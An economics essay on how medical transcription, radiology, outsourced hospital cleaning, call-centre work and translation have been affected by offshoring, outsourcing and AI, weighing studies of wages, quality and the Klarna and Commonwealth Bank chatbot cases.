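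Transcribers removed most of the errors that speech recognition software made in medical notes. Li Zhou and colleagues (2018) examined 217 dictated notes from two American health systems and found errors in 7.4% of the words in the software's drafts. The error rate fell to 0.4% after a transcriber reviewed the drafts, and was 0.3% in the notes that doctors signed. Many hospitals nevertheless dropped the transcriber and had doctors correct their own drafts on screen, much as telephone companies had shifted the operator's work to the caller. The hospitals saved the transcriber's wages, but the corrections now took up the time of doctors, who earned several times as much.

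The number of transcribers fell to about 84,000 by 2012 and around 60,000 by 2020. Their median pay was about $34,000 a year in 2012 and only a few thousand dollars higher a decade later, so it clearly fell after inflation.

Since about 2023 hospitals have been adopting AI programs that listen to the whole appointment and draft the note, so the doctor no longer dictates. These programs can invent text, which typists seldom did. In *Careless Whisper*, Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-recognition model that some medical products used, and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts. The recordings weren't of medical appointments, and newer systems may do better. But an invented sentence can make perfect sense, unlike many ordinary speech-recognition errors, and a doctor checking the note at the end of the day has only memory to compare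 it with.

Of these occupations, transcription most clearly supports the claim that jobs go to cheaper producers regardless of quality. Software and doctors took over most of the typing, even though the software's uncorrected drafts were much worse than a transcriber's work. Few transcribers protected their jobs by mastering the software.

### Why radiology stayed at home

Radiologists interpret X-rays and other scans, which most hospitals could send anywhere by the early 2000s. American radiologists earned many times what Indian ones did, and newspapers reported that Indian doctors were reading American scans. Blinder mentions in a footnote that Frank Levy and Kyoung-Hee Yu, who investigated the trade at MIT in 2006, regarded the offshoring of radiology as an urban myth.

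American hospitals did send scans abroad, mostly at night, but the readers were usually American-trained radiologists who had moved to places such as Sydney, where it was daytime. A doctor who reads scans for an American hospital needs a licence from the patient's state, which normally requires residency training in North America. The hospital and its malpractice insurer must also approve the doctor. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, doesn't pay for services performed outside the United States. A radiologist in Sydney could therefore give an emergency doctor a preliminary reading, but a colleague in America had to read the scan again in the morning to produce the report that Medicare paid for.

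Under these rules, an Indian radiologist couldn't compete on price, however good the reading was. The hospital could buy only from a small group of licensed radiologists, who charged American rates. The rules may have made patients safer, but they excluded skilled foreign radiologists along with poor ones, so the case shows little about how much quality buyers would have given up for a lower price. British evidence also suggests that licensing protected workers. Liu and Trefler cite a study by Chiara Criscuolo and Luis Garicano in which rising imports of services increased both pay and employment in licensed occupations.

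### Radiology and AI

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

Deena Mousa, writing in Works in Progress in 2025, reports that American residency programmes instead offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year and that vacancy rates were at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, or about 9% more after inflation. The Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's prediction. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, because he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

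In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) describe an experiment at MIT in which an AI tool for reading chest X-rays outperformed two thirds of the radiologists. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. They tended to overrule the tool when it was confident and follow it when it was unsure, which is nearly the opposite of what they should have done.

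That counts against the tool-user claim, at least the version in which access to AI is enough to put a worker ahead. It also counts against the expectation that a better machine will take the job at once. The tool in the experiment couldn't use the medical histories and conversations that radiologists draw on when they interpret a scan. Mousa cites research in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors and supervising examinations. A hospital that automated every reading would still need people to do that other work and to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis.

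Demand has also mattered, because doctors order more scans as imaging gets faster and the population ages. Radiologists have so far used the time that tools save them to read more scans. Hospitals have unfilled posts, so they have had little reason to dismiss radiologists who don't use AI. Langlotz's prediction that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't therefore remains largely untested.

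Much of the price of reading a scan depends on what Medicare decides to pay, and cheaper competition has had little to do with it. Medicare sets doctors' fees by multiplying a fee scale by a dollar amount, which fell from about $36 in 2015 to about $32 in 2025, a cut of roughly a third after inflation.

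## Hospital cleaners, janitors and guards on outside contracts

Hospitals cannot move cleaning jobs abroad, but they can hand them to local contractors. In 1983 the British government told health authorities to invite bids for cleaning, catering and laundry, and many English hospitals have used private cleaning firms since. The health services of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have rejected outsourced cleaning, perhaps because of worries about infection.

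Like the factory workers who faced Chinese imports, cleaners had no new machine to learn to use. It isn't obvious why a contractor would leave wards dirtier than hospital managers want, since the managers walk through them every day.

### Why contractors cut too much

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain how a contractor can lower quality without deceiving anyone. Their main example is prisons, but the argument applies equally well to cleaning. Contracts are what economists call incomplete, meaning that they can't cover everything. A hospital can specify how often to mop a ward, but it can't list every surface or foresee every situation. If the contractor saves money on something the contract doesn't mention, the hospital may see the result, unlike buyers of generic medicines, who couldn't see the quality at all, but it can't sue because the contractor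 hasn't breached the contract.

Whoever controls the service decides anything the contract doesn't specify. A contractor can therefore cut costs without the hospital's permission, which a manager on the hospital's own staff would need.

Let e be the effort that the person in charge puts into cutting costs, measured in money. It lowers costs by c(e), and it lowers the quality that the contract doesn't cover by b(e), also measured in money. The net gain to everyone together is

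c(e) − b(e) − e.

This is largest where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. The term c′(e) is the extra saving from a little more effort, b′(e) is the extra harm, and 1 is the cost of the extra effort. The contractor keeps the saving and pays for the effort, but the hospital and its patients suffer the harm. The contractor therefore increases effort until c′(e) = 1, which is beyond the best level.

Suppose that effort e put into cutting costs saves c(e) = 4√e and does harm b(e) = 2√e. (Hart and colleagues assume that the added harm doesn't shrink as cuts deepen, but this simpler curve also leads to excessive cutting.) Each extra unit of effort saves about 2/√e, so the contractor stops at e = 4, where the extra saving has fallen to 1. The contractor has then saved 8, put in 4 of effort and done 4 of harm, for a net gain of zero. The best choice for everyone is e = 1, which saves 4, takes 1 of effort and does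 2 of harm, for a net gain of 1.

By contrast, an in-house manager in the model puts too little work into developing ideas. The manager and the hospital bargain over each idea and split the gain equally, so the manager gets only half the reward for the work.

| Who chooses | Effort | Saving | Harm to quality | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| In-house manager | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
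| Best for everyone | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

These figures for the in-house manager assume that the hospital can't use the ideas without the manager. If it could, the manager would have even less reason to look for them.

The hospital in this example does better to keep its own cleaners, but that depends on how much harm the cuts do. If the cuts did only a fifth as much harm, the contractor's choice would produce a net gain of 3.2, compared with about 2.4 for the in-house manager's. Contractors can also have more reason to think of improvements, because the hospital has to pay them extra for any that the contract didn't include. Hart and colleagues therefore find that, in general, contractors always have lower costs, but quality may be higher or lower.

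A hospital that expects the contractor to cut quality can bargain for a lower price at the start, so it won't necessarily lose money. But the hospital and the contractor are still worse off together than they could have been. If patients could judge cleanliness and easily go elsewhere, the contractor would lose income whenever quality dropped, and the problem would disappear. Most patients in an ambulance can't judge a hospital's cleanliness and choose another one.

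Hart and colleagues also describe such cuts at a detention centre in New Jersey, which a company called ESMOR ran for the American immigration service. ESMOR won the contract with a far lower bid than a rival's, partly because it planned to pay its staff less. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but ESMOR found it could comply by hiring former warehouse guards. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The trouble came partly from gaps in the contract, but ESMOR also broke the terms on training, and the immigration service did too little to enforce them.

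### Infections in English hospitals

MRSA is a bacterium that resists several common antibiotics and can kill patients if it gets into their blood. *Outsourcing Cleaning Services Increases MRSA Incidence* (Toffolutti et al., 2017) compared 126 English hospital trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals, using infection records from 2010 to 2014 linked to surveys of patients and staff. Trusts that used outside cleaners had about 2.3 cases of MRSA per 100,000 days that patients spent in a bed, compared with about 1.5 at trusts that employed their own.

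The outsourcing trusts also had fewer cleaners per bed, and patients rated their hospitals as less clean. They spent less on cleaning, although that comparison excludes the cost of treating the infections.

The word "increases" in the title is too strong for this study design. Trusts chose whether to outsource, and a trust that was short of money might have both hired a contractor and run overcrowded wards. MRSA rates also depend on antibiotic use, screening and whether doctors and nurses wash their hands. Staff at the outsourcing trusts reported worse access to handwashing facilities, which could mean that contract cleaners were slow to refill the soap or that the hospitals had too few basins, which cleaners could not have fixed.

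The difference is also small in absolute terms, at roughly two extra cases a year in a trust with 800 beds, nearly all of them occupied. One outbreak could cause that in a single trust, but chance is a less likely explanation for a gap across 126 trusts.

A difference-in-differences study, like the one on dial telephones, would be better evidence. Still, the lower staffing makes it more believable that outsourcing caused some of the harm, because employing fewer cleaners is the obvious way for a contractor to save money.

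For *Cutting hours through outsourcing* (2026), Godechot and Lojkine interviewed managers, workers and union representatives in cleaning and catering in France. One cleaning supervisor said it takes at least 20 minutes to clean an office properly, but the schedule allows five or six. A catering assistant estimated that her team at a clinic shrank from ten people to six after a contractor took over. Contractors bid against each other for each site, and staffing is one of the few things they can cut to lower the price. Godechot and Lojkine also cite Dan Zuberi's research on Canadian hospitals, where outsourced cleaners had to work faster, hygiene got worse and infections rose at the same time.

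These were only a handful of interviews, and people on different sides gave different accounts. A manager at a cleaning company argued that hospitals tend to neglect their own cleaners, who become more efficient once a specialist firm trains and supervises them. That may well be true in some hospitals, and it would explain a smaller team, but not a schedule that allows a quarter of the time a job needs.

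### The same job for less money

The share of American janitors who worked for contractors rose from 16% in the mid-1980s to 22% at the end of the 1990s, and the share of security guards rose from 40% to 50%. Dube and Kaplan (2010), in *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?*, used official household surveys to study how this affected pay. Contract janitors earned $7.89 an hour on average, 14% less than in-house janitors. Contract guards earned $8.50, 21% less than in-house guards.

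Some of this gap might exist because contractors hire less experienced or less educated people. After adjusting for age, schooling, location and other differences, Dube and Kaplan estimate that contracted janitors earn 4 to 7% less and contracted guards 8 to 24% less. The range for guards is wide because the estimate depends on the method. The most convincing comparison follows people surveyed twice, a year apart, who moved between a contractor and a direct employer while doing the same kind of work. In that group, janitors earned about 7% less when they worked for a contractor, and guards about 8 to 11% less. A person's ability doesn't change much in a year, so differences in skill can't explain the whole gap.

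Contractors didn't make up for lower wages with better benefits. Only 24% of contract janitors had health insurance through their job, compared with 49% of those employed directly. Much of that gap came from differences between the workers, though, because janitors who switched to contractors lost only about 5 percentage points of coverage, while guards who switched lost about 15 points.

Dube and Kaplan found that industries that had paid janitors and guards unusually well were the most likely to cut their own cleaning and security staff, so the lower pay at contractors can't be explained by low-paying companies outsourcing more. Most of the lost pay came from the middle and upper end of the range, because the minimum wage left little room for pay at the bottom to fall. Office clerks who worked for the same contractors suffered no clear penalty, which suggests that these firms didn't pay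 everybody badly.

*The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing* (Goldschmidt and Schmieder, 2016) uses German social security records to study what happens to a whole team when its employer outsources it, which the American data can't show. It identifies these cases by finding groups of workers who left a large employer together and joined a cleaning, catering, security or logistics firm. If a bank's canteen staff all move to a catering company in the same year and the bank doesn't replace them, it has almost certainly outsourced its canteen, and the staff probably still cook in the same kitchen.

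A study of German employers identified about 1,000 cases in which cleaners, cooks, guards or drivers were moved to an outside contractor. These workers were about as likely to remain employed as similar workers who weren't outsourced, but their wages fell by around 10% over ten years. This seems to be because large German employers share some of their success with all their staff. An employer that pays its other workers 10% above the usual rate also pays its cleaners, cooks, guards and drivers about 8% extra. Workers who moved to a contractor lost this premium, and the loss was large enough to explain the whole fall in their wages.

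Under French law, workers keep their contract when their job moves to a new employer, including their hourly pay and hours. Godechot and Lojkine followed 4,558 outsourced cleaners, caterers and guards, 39% of whom came from private hospitals. Their yearly earnings fell by about 10% and were still down seven years later, with women and migrants losing the most. Hourly pay hardly changed, but they worked about an hour less each week and several fewer days a year. Many contracts let the employer move a cleaner to a distant site, and some cleaners would rather accept fewer hours than travel there by bus.

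Outsourced workers in France were also somewhat less likely to have a job at all in later years, so not all of these jobs survived. Where they did, the workers lost income, as most framework knitters had. But the knitters were competing with newcomers, whereas when a German cleaner moves to a different payroll and mops the same corridor for 10% less, the cheaper producer is in effect the same person.

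In the model, the contractor's saving of 8 counts as a gain, but if 2 of that came from paying the same cleaners less, that money has only moved from the cleaners to somebody else. The contract that broke even would then leave everyone, including the cleaners, 2 worse off in total.

### Contracts that did no harm

Cities have often saved money by contracting out rubbish collection, with no obvious loss of quality. Hart and colleagues cite several studies in favour of private collection, and they expect it to work because badly trained staff can't do much harm when collecting rubbish. They also mention a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico, in which the private one did best.

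Results from prisons are mixed, even within a single report. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones and rated all three very highly. But over 15 months the private prison recorded 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the public ones. The state played this down because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

Some of the evidence on cleaning is also favourable. Simon Domberger and two colleagues studied Australian cleaning contracts in the 1990s and found that competitive bidding had lowered prices while quality stayed the same or improved. In France, a technology company whose engineers cared about clean offices had kept the same cleaning contractor for five years and had recently enlarged the team. The contractor had little reason to skimp, because the client was growing and wanted more cleaning.

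Buyers also seem to know where contracts are risky. Levin and Tadelis (2007), in *Contracting for Government Services*, examined how 1,043 American cities provided services ranging from street repair to policing. City employees alone provided 60% of these services, and private firms provided at least part of another 20%. The economists asked 23 city managers how hard it would be to write and monitor a contract for each of 30 services. When a service was one standard deviation harder to contract for, cities were 8 percentage points less likely to privatise it, a drop of about 40%. Cities were also less likely to privatise services whose quality mattered a lot to residents.

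Cities turned down savings where they expected the work to suffer, which is evidence against the idea that jobs go to cheaper producers regardless of quality. Their selectiveness also helps explain why studies of quality disagree. Cities contract out rubbish collection partly because anyone can see whether the bins are empty, so its success is a poor guide to prisons. Hospital cleaning is somewhere in between, because a manager can see a dirty floor but not the bacteria on a bed rail. The manager may therefore think the contract is easier to monitor than it is.

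### Who did the work, and what it cost

In Germany, the same people often kept doing the work under a new employer. In 1993, Brazil allowed companies to outsource their security guards. According to research that Godechot and Lojkine summarise, companies then dismissed older guards, whose earnings never fully recovered, and contractors hired younger guards, who benefited from the change.

Doing the job well offered little protection in either country. The extra pay was tied to the employer, so even a good cleaner lost it when moving to a contractor. Skill may matter more in better-paid occupations, since a study of Turkey found that outsourcing lowered pay for low-skilled workers but raised it for highly skilled ones.

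The price of the work fell, though by much less than the price of yarn or cloth had. Hart and colleagues estimated that private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper than public ones. Public guards earned about 15% more than private guards, and wages made up two thirds of a prison's costs, so the difference in pay would account for the whole saving. Cities that contract out more also spend noticeably less per resident, but Levin and Tadelis caution that they can't tell from their data whether contracting is the reason.

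## Call-centre agents, from offshoring to chatbots

Some call-centre agents have faced both offshoring and automation within one working life. Around 2000, companies in rich countries began sending calls to India and later to the Philippines, where agents earned far less. Since 2023, companies have also given chats and calls to AI, which competes with agents abroad and with those still working in the companies' home countries.

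### Calls move abroad

Many of today's largest call-centre companies started between 1980 and 2000, and offshoring to cut costs helped them grow further in the early 2000s, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Por que os call centers não desaparecerão tão cedo quanto você pensa*. The wage gap is still large. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* gives monthly pay of about $243 to $1,948 for Filipino agents and an average of $2,866 for American ones. The average American agent earns about one and a half to twelve times as much, but the Philippine range comes from an outsourcing company's website and is only a rough guide.

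Rosemary Batt, Virginia Doellgast and Hyunji Kwon surveyed American and Indian call centres in the early 2000s. They found that the Indian agents had more education than the American agents, but that their managers gave them less freedom and held them more closely to scripts.

### What callers thought of offshore agents

The consultancy CFI Group surveyed American callers in the late 2000s. People who thought they had reached an agent abroad rated the service more than 20 points lower, out of 100, than people who thought the agent was in the United States. They were also less likely to say that the agent had solved their problem. But callers had to guess where the agent was, and a bad call probably made them more likely to think the agent was abroad, so the real gap is likely to be smaller.

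Jonathan Whitaker, M. S. Krishnan and Claes Fornell studied how about 150 North American companies and business units handled customer service. They reported in 2008 that customer satisfaction was lower where companies had sent the work abroad, and lower by roughly as much where they had outsourced it within the country. If that is right, accents and distance matter less than handing the work to an outside firm. A contractor that earns a fee per call has a reason to keep calls short wherever it is based.

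### Firms that brought calls back

In November 2003 Dell stopped sending support calls about two of its lines of business computers to Bangalore, because corporate customers had complained about accents and scripted answers. Home users' calls still went to India. Dell kept the better service for customers who bought computers by the thousand and could easily switch to another supplier. In 2006 it announced plans to double its Indian staff to about 20,000. In late 2008 it began offering the better service to households too, guaranteeing them an agent in North America for $12.95 a month.

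Other firms followed. Delta Air Lines stopped using Indian call centres for reservations in 2009, and the British arm of the bank Santander brought its calls back from India in 2011. Both said customers preferred the change.

Poor ratings seem to have changed where calls went more than they slowed the move abroad. The Philippines overtook India as the largest call-centre employer about 15 years ago, largely because American clients found that callers understood Filipino agents more easily. Clients paid a little more for this quality, but still far less than they would have paid at home. As with programmers, growing demand hid much of the displacement in the United States, where the number of customer service representatives grew from about 2 million in 2004 to 2.9 million in 2019.

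Offshoring fits fairly well with the claim that jobs go to cheaper producers regardless of quality. Callers rated the offshore service lower, but most companies accepted that because the offshore agents cost less. American agents had no new tool to learn, and being good at the job helped mainly those whose employers feared losing customers. The companies' cost per call fell, but callers couldn't tell whether any of the saving reached them, because they pay for support as part of the price of a computer or a bank account.

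### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claim about AI in customer service. Klarna (2024) announced in a press release that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

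All of these figures came from Klarna, which was working closely with OpenAI and hoped to list its shares in New York. Klarna didn't publish how it had calculated them, and they are hard to reconcile. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours, which is a month's work for about 2,600 people, not 700. The two numbers agree only if agents were handling nearly four chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included time customers spent waiting.

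The comparison of times may also overstate how much time the chatbot saves, because it probably got the easier questions. If two thirds of chats were easy and took human agents 6 minutes each, while the rest were hard and took 21, the average would be 11 minutes. A chatbot that answers the easy ones in 2 minutes would then save 4 minutes on each, not 9. Satisfaction scores have the same problem, since a customer with an easy question is more likely to leave happy. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence, although customers who give up don't make repeat inquiries either.

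The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested Klarna's chatbot and found it "underwhelming", according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). It recited the company's help pages accurately, made nothing up and quickly passed him to a person. This was only one person's test, but it suggests that some of the conversations the chatbot "handled" were ones it passed to human staff.

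In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising support, and that the result was "lower quality". Newspapers reported that Klarna was hiring people again. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the Bloomberg interview, reports that the hiring pilot had only two agents, who worked remotely and chose their own hours. Klarna hoped such agents would eventually replace the few thousand it already used through outside suppliers. Siemiatkowski still expected the company's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, as it left most vacancies unfilled.

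His admission is stronger evidence than the 2024 press release, because it was against the company's interest. But Klarna has never published a measure of how far quality fell, and it had reported that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents. Perhaps the average customer was content while those with complicated problems were not, which would also explain why Klarna responded by guaranteeing that anyone could reach a person.

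Klarna has since relied on the chatbot more. WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026) says the assistant handles 80% of chats with no fall in satisfaction, and Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that Klarna now says it does the work of more than 850 agents. Both analysts appear to be repeating the company's own figures. Siemiatkowski has described human support as a service for VIPs, much as Dell came to charge for an American voice. Klarna's results for the end of 2025 showed that headcount had fallen 49% in three years while revenue doubled. The headcount figure covers the whole company, and most of its support agents worked for suppliers, so it doesn't show how many agents lost their jobs.

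### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that the bank expected the bot to save 2,000 calls a week.

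Even if the bot had saved 2,000 calls a week, that would be about nine calls a day for each of the 45 people, and most call-centre agents take several times that number. Either these were very long calls or the bank had other reasons for choosing 45.

The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing. *WIN*, its statement to members, described managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank wouldn't disclose its call volumes. In August the bank gave way. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the 45 workers choose whether to stay, move within the bank or leave with a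 payment.

Nobody outside the bank has seen the call records. The bank's admission makes the union's account of rising calls believable, but more calls don't prove that the bot answered them badly. Demand might have risen for some other reason and overwhelmed a bot that worked. The case does show that the bank overestimated what the cheaper bot would save, and that a union and a tribunal helped to protect 45 workers. The reversal affected fewer than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff.

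A year later the bank made a much larger cut abroad. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* reports that the bank removed hundreds of roles at Nutun, a supplier in Johannesburg. Workers there told Bloomberg that AI had gradually taken over their customer chats. One insider put the saving at tens of millions a year. Over the same period the bank hired more than 140 people for its contact centres in Australia.

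The bank has not reversed the South African cuts. The agents there did much of their work by text, which is easier for AI to handle than speech. A bank can also shrink a contract with a foreign supplier without an Australian union taking it to a tribunal.

At home, the bank has mostly cut technology jobs. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the union counts more than 1,000 cuts of all kinds in 2026. The bank says more than 500 of those affected have moved to other roles there. In November a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the four biggest banks to explain their cuts. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Ed Husic, complaining that the banks were "getting that work done offshore" while reporting healthy profits.

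### Cuts that lasted

Salesforce, an American software company, hasn't reversed its cuts either. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI had let it reduce its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. Salesforce moved some of those people to other jobs. The company sells AI agents for customer service, so the announcement also promoted its product, and it has published no independent comparison of its service before and after the cuts.

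The companies that employ offshore agents are planning for the same change. TP (formerly Teleperformance), whose share price fell sharply when Klarna made its 2024 claim, aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The head of its competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could cut the cost of support by 25 to 50%.

Pressure from executives may explain why some firms cut jobs before they know what the AI can do. In a survey of 321 customer service leaders by the research company Gartner, 91% said that their executives were pressing them to introduce AI. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefit. Only a quarter of the surveyed companies' AI projects had delivered the expected return.

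### What an answer costs

*Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and at pennies with AI. The AI figure is roughly the cost of the computing. Companies that sell AI support charge more. Intercom, one of the best known, has charged 99 cents for each problem its software resolves.

At 99 cents per problem, the AI is much cheaper than an American agent, but it may save little or nothing compared with a Filipino agent near the bottom of the pay range. If an agent resolves 1,000 problems a month, wages on Rogelberg's figures come to about $2.87 per problem in the United States and between $0.24 and $1.95 in the Philippines. Buildings, managers and telephone lines add to the costs in both countries.

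Gartner predicts that by 2030 an AI resolution will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore agents cost now, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). That would make AI a poor bargain for firms with cheap agents. The forecast is doubtful because the price of running a model of any given ability has dropped steeply every year, but it could still be right if companies use AI for harder problems that need more computing.

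If AI were only slightly cheaper than an offshore agent, replacing one with the other would be so-so automation.

### Shrinking worldwide and growing in the Philippines

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI would make some kinds of job "totally, totally gone", and gave customer support as his example. By May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly jobs would go. The employment figures published since then partly support both statements.

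Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, finds that global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the first such falls since the series began in 2009, and the latest is the steepest. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise in step with other office work, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

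In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and related services added about 60,000 workers and reached 1.68 million, according to the industry association's count in June 2026. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist JC Punongbayan, gives 1.9 million for the wider outsourcing industry, which includes work such as IT services. Torsten Slok's chart, which shows call-centre jobs nearly doubling to 2 million in ten years, uses the wider figure and so overstates the number of people answering calls.

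These results are compatible, mainly because the Philippines has a small share of the world's agents. If there are about 15 million agents worldwide, as the research firm Cavell estimates, a 5.3% fall is a loss of about 800,000 jobs. Even three years of Philippine growth at the latest rate would replace fewer than a quarter of them.

Some of the jobs lost in rich countries may have moved to Manila. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) cites official figures showing that the number of customer service representatives in the United States has fallen from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, a loss of 106,000. Offshoring has continued since chatbots arrived, and AI may even be helping it. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when software helps with language. TP, for example, has begun using software that softens Indian agents' accents as they speak, which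 addresses one of the complaints Dell's customers made in 2003.

The two counts also measure different things. Revelio Labs' *RPLS Methodology* says the company builds its American employment figures from more than 100 million profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, adjusted to resemble the national workforce. If its world figures rest on similar data, they will miss many agents who have no profile, and they will lag when agents who lose their jobs don't update theirs. The Philippine association counts its industry's workers, including some back-office workers who never speak to customers. It also has an interest in showing that the industry is healthy. Its figure of 60,000 is for growth in 2025, while Revelio's series runs into 2026.

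Growth doesn't rule out displacement, as Punongbayan points out, because the industry might have hired more people without AI. In July 2026 the industry cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million people to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The lower figure is slightly below today's level. The industry's leaders blame AI, more cautious clients and foreign competition, while Punongbayan thinks the cut came partly because the old target was too ambitious. Proposals in the United States to restrict offshore call centres may also be deterring clients. Cavell expects there to be 16.8 million agents worldwide in 2029, and estimates that there would be 1.9 million more without automation. Its forecast of growth is hard to reconcile with the decline Revelio has already recorded.

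Call centres have adjusted largely by hiring fewer people. Contact Center Pipeline puts yearly staff turnover in American call centres at 30 to 45%, so a company can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. Telephone operators left at a similar rate in the 1920s. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that American job advertisements for customer service are now about 10% below their pre-pandemic level and that pay growth has stalled since May 2025.

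### Where the agents went

Outsourced call centres used to be one of the surest ways into office work in poorer countries, especially for women and young people. Revelio studied where agents in middle-income countries went after leaving. Only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software, data or managing client accounts, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher than before. Half went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Revelio can't tell who left because of AI, and call centres had high turnover long before AI, so these figures are better evidence of agents' prospects than of the damage done by chatbots.

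The agents who remain get the harder work. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that AI is taking routine calls and leaving people with problems that take longer. Experienced agents are better placed to handle these problems, which gives the tool-user claim some support. In one study, an AI assistant also helped agents resolve 15% more problems an hour. But nothing in the accounts from Klarna, Salesforce or Commonwealth Bank suggests that the agents who used AI best were more likely to keep their jobs. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank handed whole chats or calls to software, and the Johannesburg agents lost their work when the bank reduced the contract.

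It is less clear that the replacement service was worse. Klarna's chief executive admitted that quality had fallen, but the company's satisfaction scores showed no decline, and no outsider has measured the service at any of the three companies. Customers with unusual problems are the most likely to notice a decline, but they are a minority, so their ratings have little effect on an average score. It is equally hard to say whether chatbots have made support cheaper for customers, since Klarna and the bank don't charge for it separately.

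## Translators and machine translation

If learning a new tool protects workers, it should have protected translators. They have had longer than most office workers to learn to use AI, because Google has offered free machine translation since 2006, and nearly all of them have done so. Fan (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, cites a Chinese industry report's figure that 99.1% of professional translators work with AI. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) found that freelancers and agencies in Europe use machine translation in more than half of their work.

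### From translating to post-editing

Freelance translators work for clients directly or through agencies, which usually pay by the number of words in the original. Translators used to translate the original themselves. In post-editing, the agency runs it through a machine first, and the translator corrects the result. Speech-recognition software had already changed medical transcription in the same way.

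Agencies pay less per word for post-editing than for translation because they expect it to be faster. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) surveyed 370 freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland, mostly in 2024. Belgian agencies paid an average of 10 cents a word for translation and 6 cents for post-editing. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports deeper cuts. A translator of legal and financial texts says agencies halved their rates, and a Czech subtitler says a large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video.

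A translator whose rate is cut by 40% has to work 67% faster to earn the same per hour. In 2010 Mirko Plitt and François Masselot timed 12 translators at the software company Autodesk and found that post-editing made them 74% faster on average. The table applies that average to the three pay cuts.

| Work | Cut in rate | Speed needed to earn the same | Hourly pay if 74% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
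| Belgian agencies, average | 40% | 1.7 times | up 4% |
| Legal and financial texts | 50% | 2 times | down 13% |
| Czech subtitles | 70% | 3.3 times | down 48% |

Individual gains in the Autodesk test ranged from 20% to 131%, so at Belgian rates the translator who gained least would have earned 28% less per hour. The test used software manuals and an older kind of machine translation. Today's drafts need fewer corrections, but a translator still has to compare every sentence with the original. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that doing this properly was "two or three times harder than pure translation work".

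Agencies also pay less, or sometimes nothing, for sentences that resemble ones already in their files. Belgian freelancers reported such discounts in 72% of their translation arrangements with agencies and 81% of their post-editing arrangements. Because the agency fixes the rate per word in advance, a translator who gets a bad draft works longer for the same pay.

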